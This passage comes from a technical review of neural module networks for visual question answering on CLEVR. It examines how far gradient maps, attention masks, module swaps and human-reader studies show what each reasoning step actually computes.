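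### Gradient pictures and swapped modules

Since no one can read a map with 128 channels directly, Johnson and colleagues examined the modules with gradients. They added up the scores of all possible answers, *S* = Σₐ *s*ₐ, and calculated how strongly *S* responds to small changes at each position *k* of the final feature map:

*g*ₖ = ‖∂*S* / ∂*h*ₖ‖

The symbol *h*ₖ stands for the 128 numbers at position *k*. The values *g*ₖ form a heat map when laid over the image. In the published examples, the heat map highlights the right objects even for complicated descriptions. When Johnson and colleagues swapped one module for another, such as purple for blue, left for right or "and" for "or", both the heat map and the answer changed drastically. They concluded that "the individual modules do in fact perform their intended functions".

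Mascharka and colleagues, whose own modules pass only attention masks, showed why such pictures can't verify a step in the middle of a program. They made a gradient picture for a step that should select a brown cylinder, in a program ending in `query_color`. Then they replaced `query_color` with `query_size`. The output of the earlier step can't have changed, because the engine computes it before it reaches the query. But the picture of that step did change. By the chain rule, the gradient at an intermediate map *h*ₜ includes the effect of every later module:

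∂*S*/∂*h*ₜ = (∂*S*/∂*h*_T) · (∂*h*_T/∂*h*_T₋₁) · … · (∂*h*ₜ₊₁/∂*h*ₜ)

where *h*_T is the final map. The picture therefore shows which regions matter to the rest of the computation, which may differ from the regions the step selected.

This objection doesn't invalidate the original pictures, because Johnson and colleagues took them at the final map, where no later modules interfere. Mascharka and colleagues accept that gradient pictures can be reasonable there. To show a chain of reasoning, Johnson and colleagues displayed a series of questions, each one module longer than the last, and used the final map for each. But each picture shows the joint result of all the modules, and many ways of dividing the work among them could have produced it.

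The swaps are better evidence than the pictures because they are interventions. If replacing `filter_color[purple]` with `filter_color[blue]` changes the answer from the number of purple cubes to the number of blue cubes, the system is using the colour module, and the two colour modules differ in a way that matches their names. But the swap doesn't show where the selection takes place. The purple module might leave every object in the map and only add a mark meaning "purple" to some of the 128 channels, for `count` to apply later. Swapping in the blue module would then add a different mark and change the count as expected, even though neither module had filtered anything.

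A few successful swaps also don't show how reliable the modules are. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, came closer to measuring this with questions about single concepts, such as "How many red objects are there?" Johnson and colleagues' system answered 90.6% of them correctly, with similar scores for colour, material, shape and size. This suggests that the modules for these words usually support the right count, although a wrong count could come from either the filter or `count`.

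The system did worse on new combinations of colour and shape. On the CoGenT test, it scored 96.6% with the colour palettes it had trained on and 73.7% when cubes and cylinders exchanged palettes. Johnson and colleagues found that it did no better than a standard attention network on questions about shape or colour. At least some modules had learned to do what their names describe only for the combinations of objects in the training images.

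### How few programs keep the program readable

Both systems need annotation to produce readable programs, and annotation is expensive outside a computer-generated dataset. Vedantam and colleagues asked how little annotation would be enough. They call a program *legible* if it clearly conveys the question, and they measure legibility by how often the predicted program exactly matches the correct one.

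Their model treats the program *z* as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that the model has to infer for most questions. For an image *i*, a question *x* and an answer *a*, it assumes

*p*(*x*, *z*, *a* | *i*) = *p*(*z*) · *p*(*x* | *z*) · *p*(*a* | *z*, *i*)

In this account, a program comes first, the question expresses it in words, and running it on the image gives the answer. The program generator *q*(*z* | *x*) infers the program from the question. The modules supply *p*(*a* | *z*, *i*), as in Johnson and colleagues' system. The other two factors are new. The network *p*(*z*) has learned what programs normally look like, and the network *p*(*x* | *z*) is trained to reconstruct the question from the program.

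With these additions, the generator can learn from a question that has no annotated program. Before any module training, it learns to make the following quantity large for programs sampled from *q*:

log *p*(*x* | *z*) + β [log *p*(*z*) − log *q*(*z* | *x*)]

The first term penalizes programs that lose part of the question. A program that dropped "behind the cylinder" would make the original wording hard to reconstruct, even if it gave the right colour. The bracket, with β set to 0.1, keeps the generator's output close to normal programs.

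The bracket matters because a program can preserve all of a question's content and still be illegible. On SHAPES, with programs provided for 10% of the distinct questions, Vedantam and colleagues removed the bracket by setting β to zero. Reconstruction of the questions improved from 83.6% to 94.3%, but the share of correct programs fell from 60.2% to 23.1%. In effect, the two networks were using the programs as a code that worked well for reconstructing questions but that a human reader would misunderstand.

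The next table compares their method with Johnson and colleagues' on SHAPES. For each method, it gives the percentage of correct programs before and after training with the modules, then the accuracy of the answers on the test set.

| Questions with programs | Johnson and colleagues: programs | Answers | Vedantam and colleagues: programs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3, then 0.0 | 60.1 | 17.1, then 28.1 | 72.0 |
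| 10% | 24.3, then 6.3 | 62.0 | 60.2, then 90.6 | 94.5 |
| 15% | 47.7, then 0.0 | 61.3 | 84.9, then 95.3 | 97.0 |
| 20% | 58.4, then 43.8 | 78.6 | 90.2, then 96.9 | 97.0 |

With the older method, the generator lost correct programs it had already learned. When the modules answer little better than chance, their rewards are mostly noise, and REINFORCE pulls the generator away from its examples. Results varied widely between runs, especially at 5% for the new method and 20% for the old one.

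On CLEVR, both methods received 1,000 questions with annotated programs, 0.143% of the total. The new method predicted 93.9% of programs and 95.5% of answers correctly, while the older one predicted 63.1% of programs and 79.4% of answers correctly. The older method therefore answered at least 16% of questions correctly with a program that didn't match the annotation. Some of those programs may have been equivalent to the annotated ones, but many correct answers probably came with a misleading program.

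The new method had more help than the figure of 1,000 suggests. Vedantam and colleagues trained *p*(*z*) on all the programs in CLEVR's training set, without their questions. For SHAPES they generated 1,848 programs from the rules of the program language, an approach that would be more practical where nobody has written programs in advance. They also averaged the CLEVR results over the best 15 of 20 runs, chosen by program accuracy after the first stage.

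Given an image and the answer "yes", their model can also sample programs that should produce that answer. A person can then check whether the programs are consistent with one another and whether they change sensibly when the answer becomes "no". The published examples pass both checks. Vedantam and colleagues describe their system as "right for the right reasons", but they report accuracy only for programs and answers. A correct program shows that the system translated the question properly, but `find[green]` could still highlight something other than the green objects.

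## Transparency by Design: modules that pass only attention masks, 2018

To check what a module such as `find[green]` selects, a person needs an output they can lay over the picture. The modules in Johnson and colleagues' system instead output feature maps with 128 numbers for each region. David Mascharka, Philip Tran, Ryan Soklaski and Arjun Majumdar at MIT Lincoln Laboratory redesigned the modules so that every step that locates something outputs a single attention mask, and called the result a Transparency by Design network, or TbD-net. They reused the 2017 program generator and list of operations, so the question can still affect the answer only through the program.

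Earlier networks with readable masks had scored well below Johnson and colleagues' system on CLEVR, and Mascharka and colleagues wanted to show that a network could be both readable and accurate. Their best version reached 99.1%, slightly above the strongest network without programs at the time.

### From one mask to the next

As in Johnson and colleagues' system, an image network and a few shared layers, which the paper calls the stem, turn the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of features. In that system, only `scene` receives these features, and later modules get image information only through the modules before them. In a TbD-net, most modules receive the features directly, along with the mask from the previous step. Long programs therefore can't lose image details along the way, and the modules don't need to pass each other anything larger than a mask.

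| Module | Input | Output | Inner design |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Attention` | features, mask | mask | multiplies the features by the mask, then applies three convolutions |
| `Relate` | features, mask | mask | multiplies in the same way, then applies convolutions with a wide reach |
| `Same` | features, mask | mask | compares one position with all the others |
| `And` | two masks | mask | takes the smaller value at each position |
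| `Or` | two masks | mask | takes the larger value at each position |
| `Query` | features, mask | feature map | multiplies the features by the mask, then applies two convolutions |
| `Compare` | two feature maps | feature map | stacks the maps, then applies three convolutions |

After the last `Query` or `Compare`, a classifier turns the feature map into an answer.

`Attention` performs CLEVR's `filter` functions. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence system uses transparent, human-like reasoning to solve problems* gives the example "What color is the large metal cube?" The program runs `Attention[large]`, `Attention[metal]`, `Attention[cube]` and `Query[color]`, and the answer is "red". Each of these modules first computes *m*ₖ*F*ₖ, where *F*ₖ is the 128 numbers at position *k* and *m*ₖ is the value of the incoming mask there. The first module receives a mask of ones, so it works on the whole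 picture. Its output mask should be close to zero on the small objects, so `Attention[metal]` receives almost nothing from those regions. If `Attention[large]` wrongly excludes the cube, the later modules can't easily recover it, and a reader can see the step at which it disappeared.

`Relate` has to move attention across the picture, for example from a sphere to everything on its right. An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution combines each position only with its immediate neighbours. A *dilated* convolution leaves gaps, so with a dilation of 4 it combines positions four steps apart. `Relate` applies five of them, with dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1. Together they reach 16 positions in each direction, which is enough to cover the whole 14 by 14 grid.

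In a published example, `Relate[right]` receives a mask on a purple cylinder and highlights the whole area to its right, including the empty floor. CLEVR's own `relate` function would return only the objects there. The difference doesn't affect the answers, because CLEVR always follows `relate` with a filter, as Mao and colleagues point out. This also means no CLEVR question tests a relation on its own.

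`Same` takes the position *p* where the incoming mask is highest and multiplies the features there with the features at every position:

*g*ₖ = *F*ₖ ⊙ *F*ₚ

If some of the 128 channels respond to blue and the original object is blue, their products will be large wherever the picture is blue. A final layer combines the products with the incoming mask to make the new one. It needs the incoming mask to exclude the original object, because in CLEVR an object doesn't count as having the same colour as itself. Mascharka and colleagues first tried the `Relate` design for this task, but it performed poorly. They suspected that it couldn't keep track of the object it was supposed to compare with the others.

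### One car, two cars

Many attention networks compute their masks with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the regions of the picture. Mascharka and colleagues used a sigmoid, which converts each region's score *a*ₖ separately:

softmax: *m*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

sigmoid: *m*ₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ₖ))

Their example is a module that should attend to cars. With a softmax, a single car gets a value of 1, but two cars get one-half each, even though each is just as clearly a car. The table below shows the values for a picture with three regions, where a region with a car scores 5 and a region without one scores −5.

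| Picture | Softmax mask | Sigmoid mask |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Two cars | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 |
| No car | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

The softmax does worse in the last row than in the paper's own example, because the mask's values must sum to 1 even when there is nothing to find. With a sigmoid, 0.99 means the same thing in every picture, which makes masks easier to read and combine.

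`And` and `Or` rely on this. Suppose a picture has four regions, and one mask marks everything to the left of a sphere while another marks everything to the right of a cylinder.

| Mask | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the sphere | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Right of the cylinder | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| `And` (minimum) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
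| `Or` (maximum) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The dynamic module network of 2016 multiplied its masks instead, which would give 0.86 in the first region and 0.24 in the last. Products shrink as a program combines more masks. Three masks with a value of 0.9 have a product of 0.73, but their minimum is still 0.9. Neither `And` nor `Or` has any weights to train, so training can't make them do something other than what their names describe.

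### Measuring where the masks fall

The other modules do have weights, and Mascharka and colleagues measured how well their masks matched their names. They used CLEVR's generator to make 1,000 images and 10,000 questions, for which the true outline of every object is available. For each `Attention` module in a program, they checked whether the centre of mass of an attended region fell on an object that the module should have selected. The centre of mass is the average position, weighted by the mask:

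*c* = Σₖ *m*ₖ*p*ₖ / Σₖ *m*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the location of position *k*. If a mask has values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 in columns 3, 4 and 5, for instance, its centre lies at column 4.35. Precision is then the share of attended regions that fall on a right object, and recall is the share of right objects that the attended regions hit.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
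| Original | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| With a penalty on mask size | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
| With the penalty and finer features | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

In the original version, more than half of the attended regions were in the wrong place, yet only 1.3% of the answers were wrong. Most of the misplaced attention was on the empty background. When Mascharka and colleagues counted only attention on objects, precision was 0.95. They think the `Query` modules learned to ignore faint attention on the background, since it contains nothing to describe. The background attention would then not have caused wrong answers, so training would not have removed it.

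Their remedy was to add a small cost for attention itself to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = answer loss + 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × Σ *m*ₖ

where the sum runs over the masks that the program's steps produce. Precision more than doubled, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one with the worse masks.

The recall of 0.86 is harder to interpret. CLEVR programs often chain several `Attention` modules, and if each had really lost 14% of the right objects, the original version could hardly have answered 96.8% of counting questions correctly. On a coarse grid, two neighbouring objects can merge into one attended region whose centre falls on only one of them or between them. This probably caused some of the misses, which would fit the rise in recall to 0.99 with finer features.

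The finer features came from an earlier layer of the image network, on a 28 by 28 grid. Mascharka and colleagues tried them after looking at masks for closely spaced objects. In one picture, the network had to attend to the space behind a blue rubber object and in front of a large cyan cylinder, and name the shape of the object there. On the coarse grid, the mask was a rough blob and the network answered "sphere", but on the finer grid it correctly answered "cylinder". According to MIT News, inspecting the masks let the team find errors and raise accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%. That is a fair account of the change in resolution, but inspecting masks also led the team to add the penalty, which slightly lowered accuracy by itself.

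The measure covers only the `Attention` modules, and the evidence for `Relate` and `Same` is again a few sample pictures. It can also miss a mask that spills onto a neighbouring object, because the mask's centre may still be in the right place. Even so, these were the first systematic scores for the masks of a module network on CLEVR-style images, and they are much stronger evidence than the examples Andreas and colleagues had offered. The modules learned where to attend from programs and answers alone, without any correct masks in training.

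### What a readable mask leaves out

In the MIT News article, Mascharka claims "interpretable outputs at every stage of the visual reasoning process". Much of the design supports this claim. Where a mask is zero, `Query[color]` receives zeros, so it can't directly read the colour of an object that the previous step excluded. Mascharka and colleagues contrast this with networks such as Hu and colleagues', in which using the attended region is optional and the network may learn to ignore it.

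The modules also receive no words from the question beyond their own names, and the stem computes its features from the picture alone. The module that answers "How many red cubes are there?" also answers every other counting question, so it can return the right number only if the mask somehow indicates the red cubes. By contrast, one of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested on photographs mixed the image features with the sentence before the first module ran. Its `find` module produced meaningless values for most objects, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

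Information can still bypass the masks or be hidden in them. `Same` receives the features of the whole picture without multiplying them by a mask. It also compares everything with only the strongest position in the incoming mask, so if that mask highlights two objects, a reader will see two although the comparison used the features of one. The features can also leak information, because each region's 128 numbers come from a deep network that takes in the surrounding parts of the picture. Removing an object's region therefore may not remove every trace of the object.

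A mask can also contain information that a reader doesn't notice. For example, `Attention[metal]` might give metal cubes 0.99 and metal spheres 0.90. Both would look bright on a heat map, but the next module could use the difference to tell cubes from spheres. `Attention[metal]` would then have done part of the work of `Attention[cube]`. Reusing modules across questions makes this less likely, because `Attention[metal]` has no information about which module comes next. But nothing rules it out, and a mask's centre of mass wouldn't reveal it. One check would be to round every mask to zeros and ones and see whether the answers stay the same.

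`Query` and `Compare` are more obviously opaque because they output full feature maps. Every program ends with one of them, and `Query` also handles counting and existence questions. For "How many metal cylinders are there?", a reader can count the bright regions in the last mask and compare the total with the answer, but can't see how the network arrived at its number. For "Are the cube and the sphere the same size?", the reader can check that the network attended to the right two objects, but not whether it treated the cube as large or small. Mascharka and colleagues reply, correctly, that a concept like "what shape" has no place in the image to highlight, but a size can still be displayed as a word and a count as a number.

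The modules have little influence on the program. Mascharka and colleagues trained the modules on CLEVR's roughly 700,000 correct programs and used the 2017 program generator only for the test questions, which come without programs. With so many questions, each module appears in many different programs, and Andreas and colleagues expected modules to specialize under this condition.

The modules evidently need a large training set to specialize. When Mao and colleagues trained a TbD-net on 10% of the images, its accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 99.1% when trained on all of them. Using object masks to keep attention off the background raised accuracy only to 55.0%. They attribute the low accuracy to the modules having to learn operations, such as counting, as well as the meanings of words.

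They also trained the modules on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, while a fixed parser, already trained on all kinds of questions, supplied the programs. Accuracy was 98.8% on similar scenes and programs, 94.5% with programs of any length, and 91.9% when the scenes could also contain more objects. The drop may only reflect small errors accumulating in longer programs, but modules that did exactly what their names describe would have lost less accuracy.

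Finally, a mask can highlight the right region without the later steps depending on it. The multiplication guarantees that regions at zero have no direct influence, but not that highlighted regions have any. If *Transparency by Design* explains the background noise correctly, its original network highlighted many regions that had no effect on its answers. Testing whether a region is used requires changing something and watching the output. *Insertion* and *deletion* tests, for instance, add or remove the regions that a mask ranks highest and record how the prediction changes. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) applies them to masks for image classifiers. The equivalent for a TbD-net would be to erase one of two highlighted cylinders from a mask and check whether the count falls from two to one.

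### Why the cube module missed cyan cubes

The masks were useful on CoGenT, a test in which cubes and cylinders swap colour palettes between Conditions A and B. A TbD-net trained on Condition A scored 98.8% on that condition and 75.4% on Condition B, hardly better than Johnson and colleagues' system. The answers alone show that something failed on the new combinations of shape and colour, but not which step was responsible.

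Mascharka and colleagues used the attention masks to measure how often the network correctly identified an object's shape or colour, both when the combination of the two was familiar and when it was not.

| Training | Shape, familiar pairs | Shape, new pairs | Colour, familiar pairs | Colour, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A only | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| After fine-tuning on B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

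Colour modules mostly worked on new shapes, but shape modules failed on new colours. In one image, `Attention[cube]` highlighted the gray and blue cubes, missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. `Attention[brown]` correctly highlighted a brown sphere and a brown cylinder, although the training images contained no brown cylinders.

The way CoGenT divides the colours probably explains this asymmetry. In Condition A, cubes and cylinders never share a colour, so a module can tell them apart by colour alone. But cubes come in four colours, so knowing that an object is a cube doesn't help distinguish brown from gray. The score of 0.22 also suggests that the module relied on colour. Random guessing among three shapes would be right about a third of the time, while a module that relied on colour would be systematically wrong about the swapped objects.

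To correct the fault, Mascharka and colleagues trained the network further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from Condition B. Its accuracy rose to 96.3% on B and fell from 98.8% to 96.9% on A. After the same training, Johnson and colleagues' system reached 92.7% on B but fell to 76.1% on A. This difference on A after fine-tuning is the improvement of more than 20 points reported in the paper's abstract. On unfamiliar combinations without extra training, the gain over Johnson and colleagues' system was 1.7 points. Because the fine-tuning supplied the missing combinations, it doesn't show that the modules had become better at handling new ones. It also lowered the network's probability of identifying shapes in their original colours from 0.90 to 0.77, a decline that mostly didn't show in its answers.

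The masks show that the failure occurs in the shape modules, but not where the confusion begins, because all the modules work on features from the same stem. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) varied how much of a module network is shared between operations. They supplied the correct programs and tested the networks on several datasets, including CoGenT. Giving each group of related operations, such as those for colour, its own image encoder improved accuracy on new combinations more than dividing up the later modules did. This suggests that shape and colour become entangled partly in the shared features, before the network produces its first mask.

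## Stack Neural Module Networks and a test with human readers, 2018

The earlier module networks needed correct programs to do well on CLEVR. They chose one module at a time, and gradients can't pass through such a choice.

The Stack Neural Module Network, built by Ronghang Hu, Jacob Andreas, Trevor Darrell and Kate Saenko, runs all its modules at every time step and averages their results, rather than choosing one. This means it can be trained by ordinary gradient methods from the answers alone. Hu and colleagues also tested whether people found the displayed steps meaningful, and knew of no earlier study that had done this for such networks.

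### Running every module at once

A bidirectional LSTM first turns the question into one vector per word and a summary *q*. At each time step *t*, a network called the layout controller then computes

*u*ₜ = *W*₂[*W*₁,ₜ *q* + *b*₁ ; *c*ₜ₋₁] + *b*₂

*w*ₜ = softmax(MLP(*u*ₜ))

where *c*ₜ₋₁ is the blend of question words from the previous step, the semicolon joins two vectors into one, and MLP is a small neural network. The matrix *W*₁,ₜ differs from step to step, while the other parameters stay the same. The result *w*ₜ gives each module a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The controller also uses *u*ₜ to compute a new blend of words, *c*ₜ, which it passes to the modules.

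Of the nine modules, `Find`, `Transform`, `Filter`, `Scene`, `And` and `Or` produce attention masks. `Answer` handles counting, existence and description, and `Compare` handles every comparison between two masks. `NoOp` does nothing, which lets short programs fill a fixed number of steps.

A question with two branches requires the system to keep one mask while it computes another. Hu and colleagues store the masks on a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. They chose it so that modules would behave like functions in a computer program, which exchange only inputs and results. The stack has slots *A*₁ to *A*_L and a pointer *p*, a list of numbers with a 1 at the current slot and 0 elsewhere. To *push* a mask *z*, the system moves the pointer up one slot and then updates every slot *i*:

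*A*ᵢ ← *A*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *z* *p*ᵢ

Only the slot at the pointer changes. To *pop* a mask, the system reads *z* = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and moves the pointer down one slot. Both operations consist of multiplications and additions, so gradients can pass through them.

Suppose a picture shows, from left to right, a red cylinder, a blue sphere and a red cube. The question is "Is the cube the same color as the thing left of the sphere?", and its program is

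`Compare[color](Find[cube], Transform[left](Find[sphere]))`

The table shows a four-slot stack after each step. Slot 1 holds the uniform mask the system starts with, and slot 4 stays empty.

| Step | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | slot 1 |
| `Find[cube]` pushes | 0, 0, 1 | empty | slot 2 |
| `Find[sphere]` pushes | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | slot 3 |
| `Transform[left]` pops, then pushes | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | slot 3 |
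| `Compare[color]` pops twice | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | slot 1 |

`Compare` takes the masks for the cylinder and the cube and outputs "yes". Popping doesn't erase anything, but the next push would overwrite slot 2.

The table assumes that one module has all the weight at each step. Suppose instead that at the third step `Transform` has a weight of 0.9 and `Find` has 0.1. Each module works on its own copy of the stack, and the system averages the copies by weight. `Transform` puts 1, 0, 0 in slot 3. `Find` leaves 0, 1, 0 there and pushes a new mask into slot 4. After averaging, slot 3 holds 0.9, 0.1, 0, so the mask still includes the sphere faintly when `Compare` reads it.

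The pointer becomes 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, and a softmax is then supposed to sharpen it. The formula as printed would flatten it to about 0.18, 0.18, 0.44, 0.20, so the working system presumably scales the values up first.

### Accuracy with and without expert programs

Hu and colleagues trained one version on answers alone and another with an added penalty whenever the module weights differed from the expert program. They also tested both versions after replacing the soft weights with 1 for the module with the highest weight and 0 for the rest. The table gives accuracy on CLEVR in percent.

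| Training | Soft weights | One module per step |
|---|---|---|
| With expert programs | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Answers only | 93.0 | 90.0 |

When neither used expert programs, the network scored 24 points higher than End-to-End Module Networks, but it was still less accurate than a TbD-net trained on programs. Expert programs made little difference on the VQA dataset of photographs, where the network scored 66.0% with them and 65.5% without. On the later version with paired photographs, the scores were 64.0% and 64.1%. Hu and colleagues note that these questions depend more on recognition than on multi-step reasoning.

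They also trained the network to locate objects from descriptions such as "the cyan thing that is made of the same material as the yellow object". Without expert programs, adding this task to its training raised its accuracy on CLEVR questions from 93.0% to 93.9%, probably because locating objects and answering questions both use `Find` and `Transform`.

### Reading only the top module

The published displays show the module with the highest weight at each step, its output and the words that received the most attention. They leave out the other modules, which also affect the result.

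Hu and colleagues argue that this omission is small because the weights are very uneven. They measured the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one module has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. The average was 0.082 without expert programs, which they say corresponds to over 98% of the weight on one module, and 0.000075 with them, or over 99.99%. They conclude that the trained network works much like earlier module networks, which run one module at a time.

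However, some steps could be undecided even with an average this low. The average entropy would also be about 0.08 if seven steps in eight gave all the weight to one module and the eighth split it evenly between two. A reader who saw only the top module at that eighth step would miss half of the computation. The 3-point loss after switching to single choices suggests that the modules with less weight matter for at least some questions. The 1.7-point loss in the version with expert programs is harder to explain, because its entropy is low enough to allow an even split in only about one step in 9,000.

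The final answer is also a sum over time. `Answer` and `Compare` produce scores *y* for the possible answers at every step, and the system adds them all up:

*y* = Σₜ Σₘ *w*ₜ(*m*) *y*ₜ(*m*)

where *m* is `Answer` or `Compare`. If `Answer` has a weight of 0.05 at an early step, 5% of its scores enter the total, even though the display shows `Find` at that step.

The words are a larger gap in the display. `Answer` computes its scores as

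*y* = *W*₁ᵀ(*W*₂ Σ(*a* ⊙ *x*) ⊙ *W*₃*c*)

where *a* is the incoming mask, *x* the image features and *c* the blend of words. The sum contains only features under the mask, so the mask does restrict what `Answer` receives from the image. But as in End-to-End Module Networks, *c* can draw on the whole question, so a display that highlights "how many" can't show that `Answer` received nothing else from it. This bypass remains even when one module has all the weight.

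### Two tests with human readers

Hu and colleagues recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example. They compared both versions of their network with MAC, an end-to-end network that also attends to parts of the image and question in a series of steps but has no named modules.

For the clarity test, they showed readers 200 examples from each system, with the attention at each step and the final answer. The readers rated how clear it was what the system was doing, from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear").

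For the prediction test, they chose 100 questions that each system had answered correctly and 100 it had answered wrongly. This time they hid the final answer, and readers had to judge from the steps whether the system would be right. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| System | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
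| Stack network, answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

Readers clearly preferred the module networks' displays. They may have done so because MAC's displays had no module names, or because they always ran to 12 steps, more than the stack network used on average. The ratings measure only plausibility.

The prediction test comes closer to measuring whether the display is informative, but its results are weak. Only the version without expert programs is clearly above chance. The other two intervals include 50%, though MAC's barely does.

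The intervals for the three systems also overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's better to calculate the interval for the difference. The published intervals have the width expected from 200 independent judgments per system, which implies 109 correct predictions for the version with expert programs, 125 for the version without them and 113 for MAC. The version without expert programs then leads the version with them by 8 percentage points and MAC by 6, each plus or minus 9.6. Both ranges include zero, and the true uncertainty is larger if some workers judged many examples.

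The abstract claims that the model is more interpretable than other leading models, and that users can better understand its reasoning and predict its failures. The ratings support the claim about perceived clarity. The predictions show that readers got some useful information from one version of the network, but not that they got more than from MAC.

### A suspicion about expert programs

The version with the clearest steps scored lowest on prediction. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to match expert programs may produce an intuitive program by imitating the examples, while solving the problem in some other way. A network trained only on answers has no expert programs to imitate, so its program may be closer to how it works.

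This could be true, but the displayed modules do run, and in the version with expert programs they receive over 99.99% of the weight. The program can therefore be misleading only if the modules compute something different from what their names describe, or if the words carry information that the display omits. Hu and colleagues didn't measure either possibility.

Something other than faithfulness may also explain the 8-point difference. The version trained without expert programs fails on 7% of questions, compared with 3.5% for the version trained with them. Learning from expert programs may have removed the obvious failures, such as a search for the wrong object, and left subtler ones that readers find harder to spot. The difference could also be due to chance.

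Researchers could test the suspicion directly by changing the steps. They would run both versions on the same questions, erase one object from a mask or replace the words for "blue" with those for "red", and work out what answer the displayed program should now give. If the suspicion is correct, the version with expert programs would give that answer less often than the other. The module swaps by Johnson and colleagues were a small test of this kind.

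*VBVR-Pro* (2026) applies this method to a newer kind of system that generates images as intermediate reasoning steps. Removing an intermediate image or covering it with noise disrupted the result considerably more than removing or falsifying the intermediate text. Unlike ratings of clarity, this experiment shows which visible steps the result depends on.

A repeat of the prediction test would also need failures of similar difficulty from both versions, and many more judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, it would need about 600 judgments per version.

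### Later studies of whether people can predict errors

Later studies have mostly tested other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps and written reasons, and the results are mixed.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test of failure prediction, using an attention network that has no named steps. The whole study, which also asked people to guess the network's exact answers, collected 28,000 responses from 280 workers. Always guessing that the network was right would have scored 58.3%, and workers without training scored 62.7%. Workers who first practised on 50 images, learning after each one whether the network had been right, scored about 13 points higher than those without training. Adding attention maps, gradient pictures or the network's confidence scores made no significant difference, with or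 without practice. The researchers tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) had a more positive result. People who saw explanations predicted more accurately whether the system was right, but the gain was significant only for questions the system got wrong. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) also found that some kinds of explanation helped users judge which types of question a system was good at.

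Andreas, who had worked on the stack network, later helped run a randomized trial on a different task, estimating people's ages from photographs. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) report in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* that highlighting the important parts of the image did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their trust in the model, and neither did random highlights.

Other researchers have continued to measure only clarity. *Learning to Assemble Neural Module Tree Networks for Visual Grounding* (2018) used the same four-point scale for a module network that locates objects from descriptions. Six people rated 60 examples from each system but didn't have to predict any failures. The module network averaged 2.96, against 2.28 for an attention network.

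Written explanations can make people judge a system less accurately. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave VQA systems grey versions of colour images and selected questions that the systems then got wrong. The 160 participants saw the colour images and weren't told about the grey ones. Those who also saw the systems' explanations rated the systems' colour recognition higher than those who saw only the wrong answers. For one system on CLEVR images, the average rating was 2.27 out of 5 with explanations and 1.84 without. The explanations often mentioned colours that the system couldn't have seen but could guess from the question or the scene.

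In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had people judge a vision-language model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. They added a score based partly on whether a second model could confirm the explanation's details in the image. This raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points compared with showing the explanation alone, and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The improvement came from checking the explanation independently, which most displays of reasoning steps don't do.

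Readers who miss a faulty step may trust a system as much as if its reasoning were sound. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found this with flawed chains of written reasoning, where trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the final answer. Readers who do notice a faulty step still can't be sure the answer is wrong, because *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports only a weak link in vision-language models between correct answers and steps that match the image. Predicting failures is therefore a different skill from finding faulty steps, and Hu and colleagues tested only whether readers could predict failures.

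*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to test whether people can find errors in a language model's reasoning. The researchers insert a known error into a chain of reasoning and ask participants to pick the step where it occurs or answer "No error". The same method would suit a module network. Researchers could move one mask to the wrong object, let the remaining steps run and see whether readers find the altered step.

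## Neural-Symbolic VQA: exact programs over a table of objects, 2018

In the module networks described so far, training determined what most of the steps computed, so a module called `filter_shape[cube]` might or might not select cubes. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) instead wrote every step as ordinary Python code. Their system, NS-VQA, uses neural networks only to turn the picture into a table of objects and the question into a program. The code then runs the program on the table.

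NS-VQA scored 99.8% on CLEVR, compared with 99.1% for the best TbD-net.

### Two parsers and 40 functions

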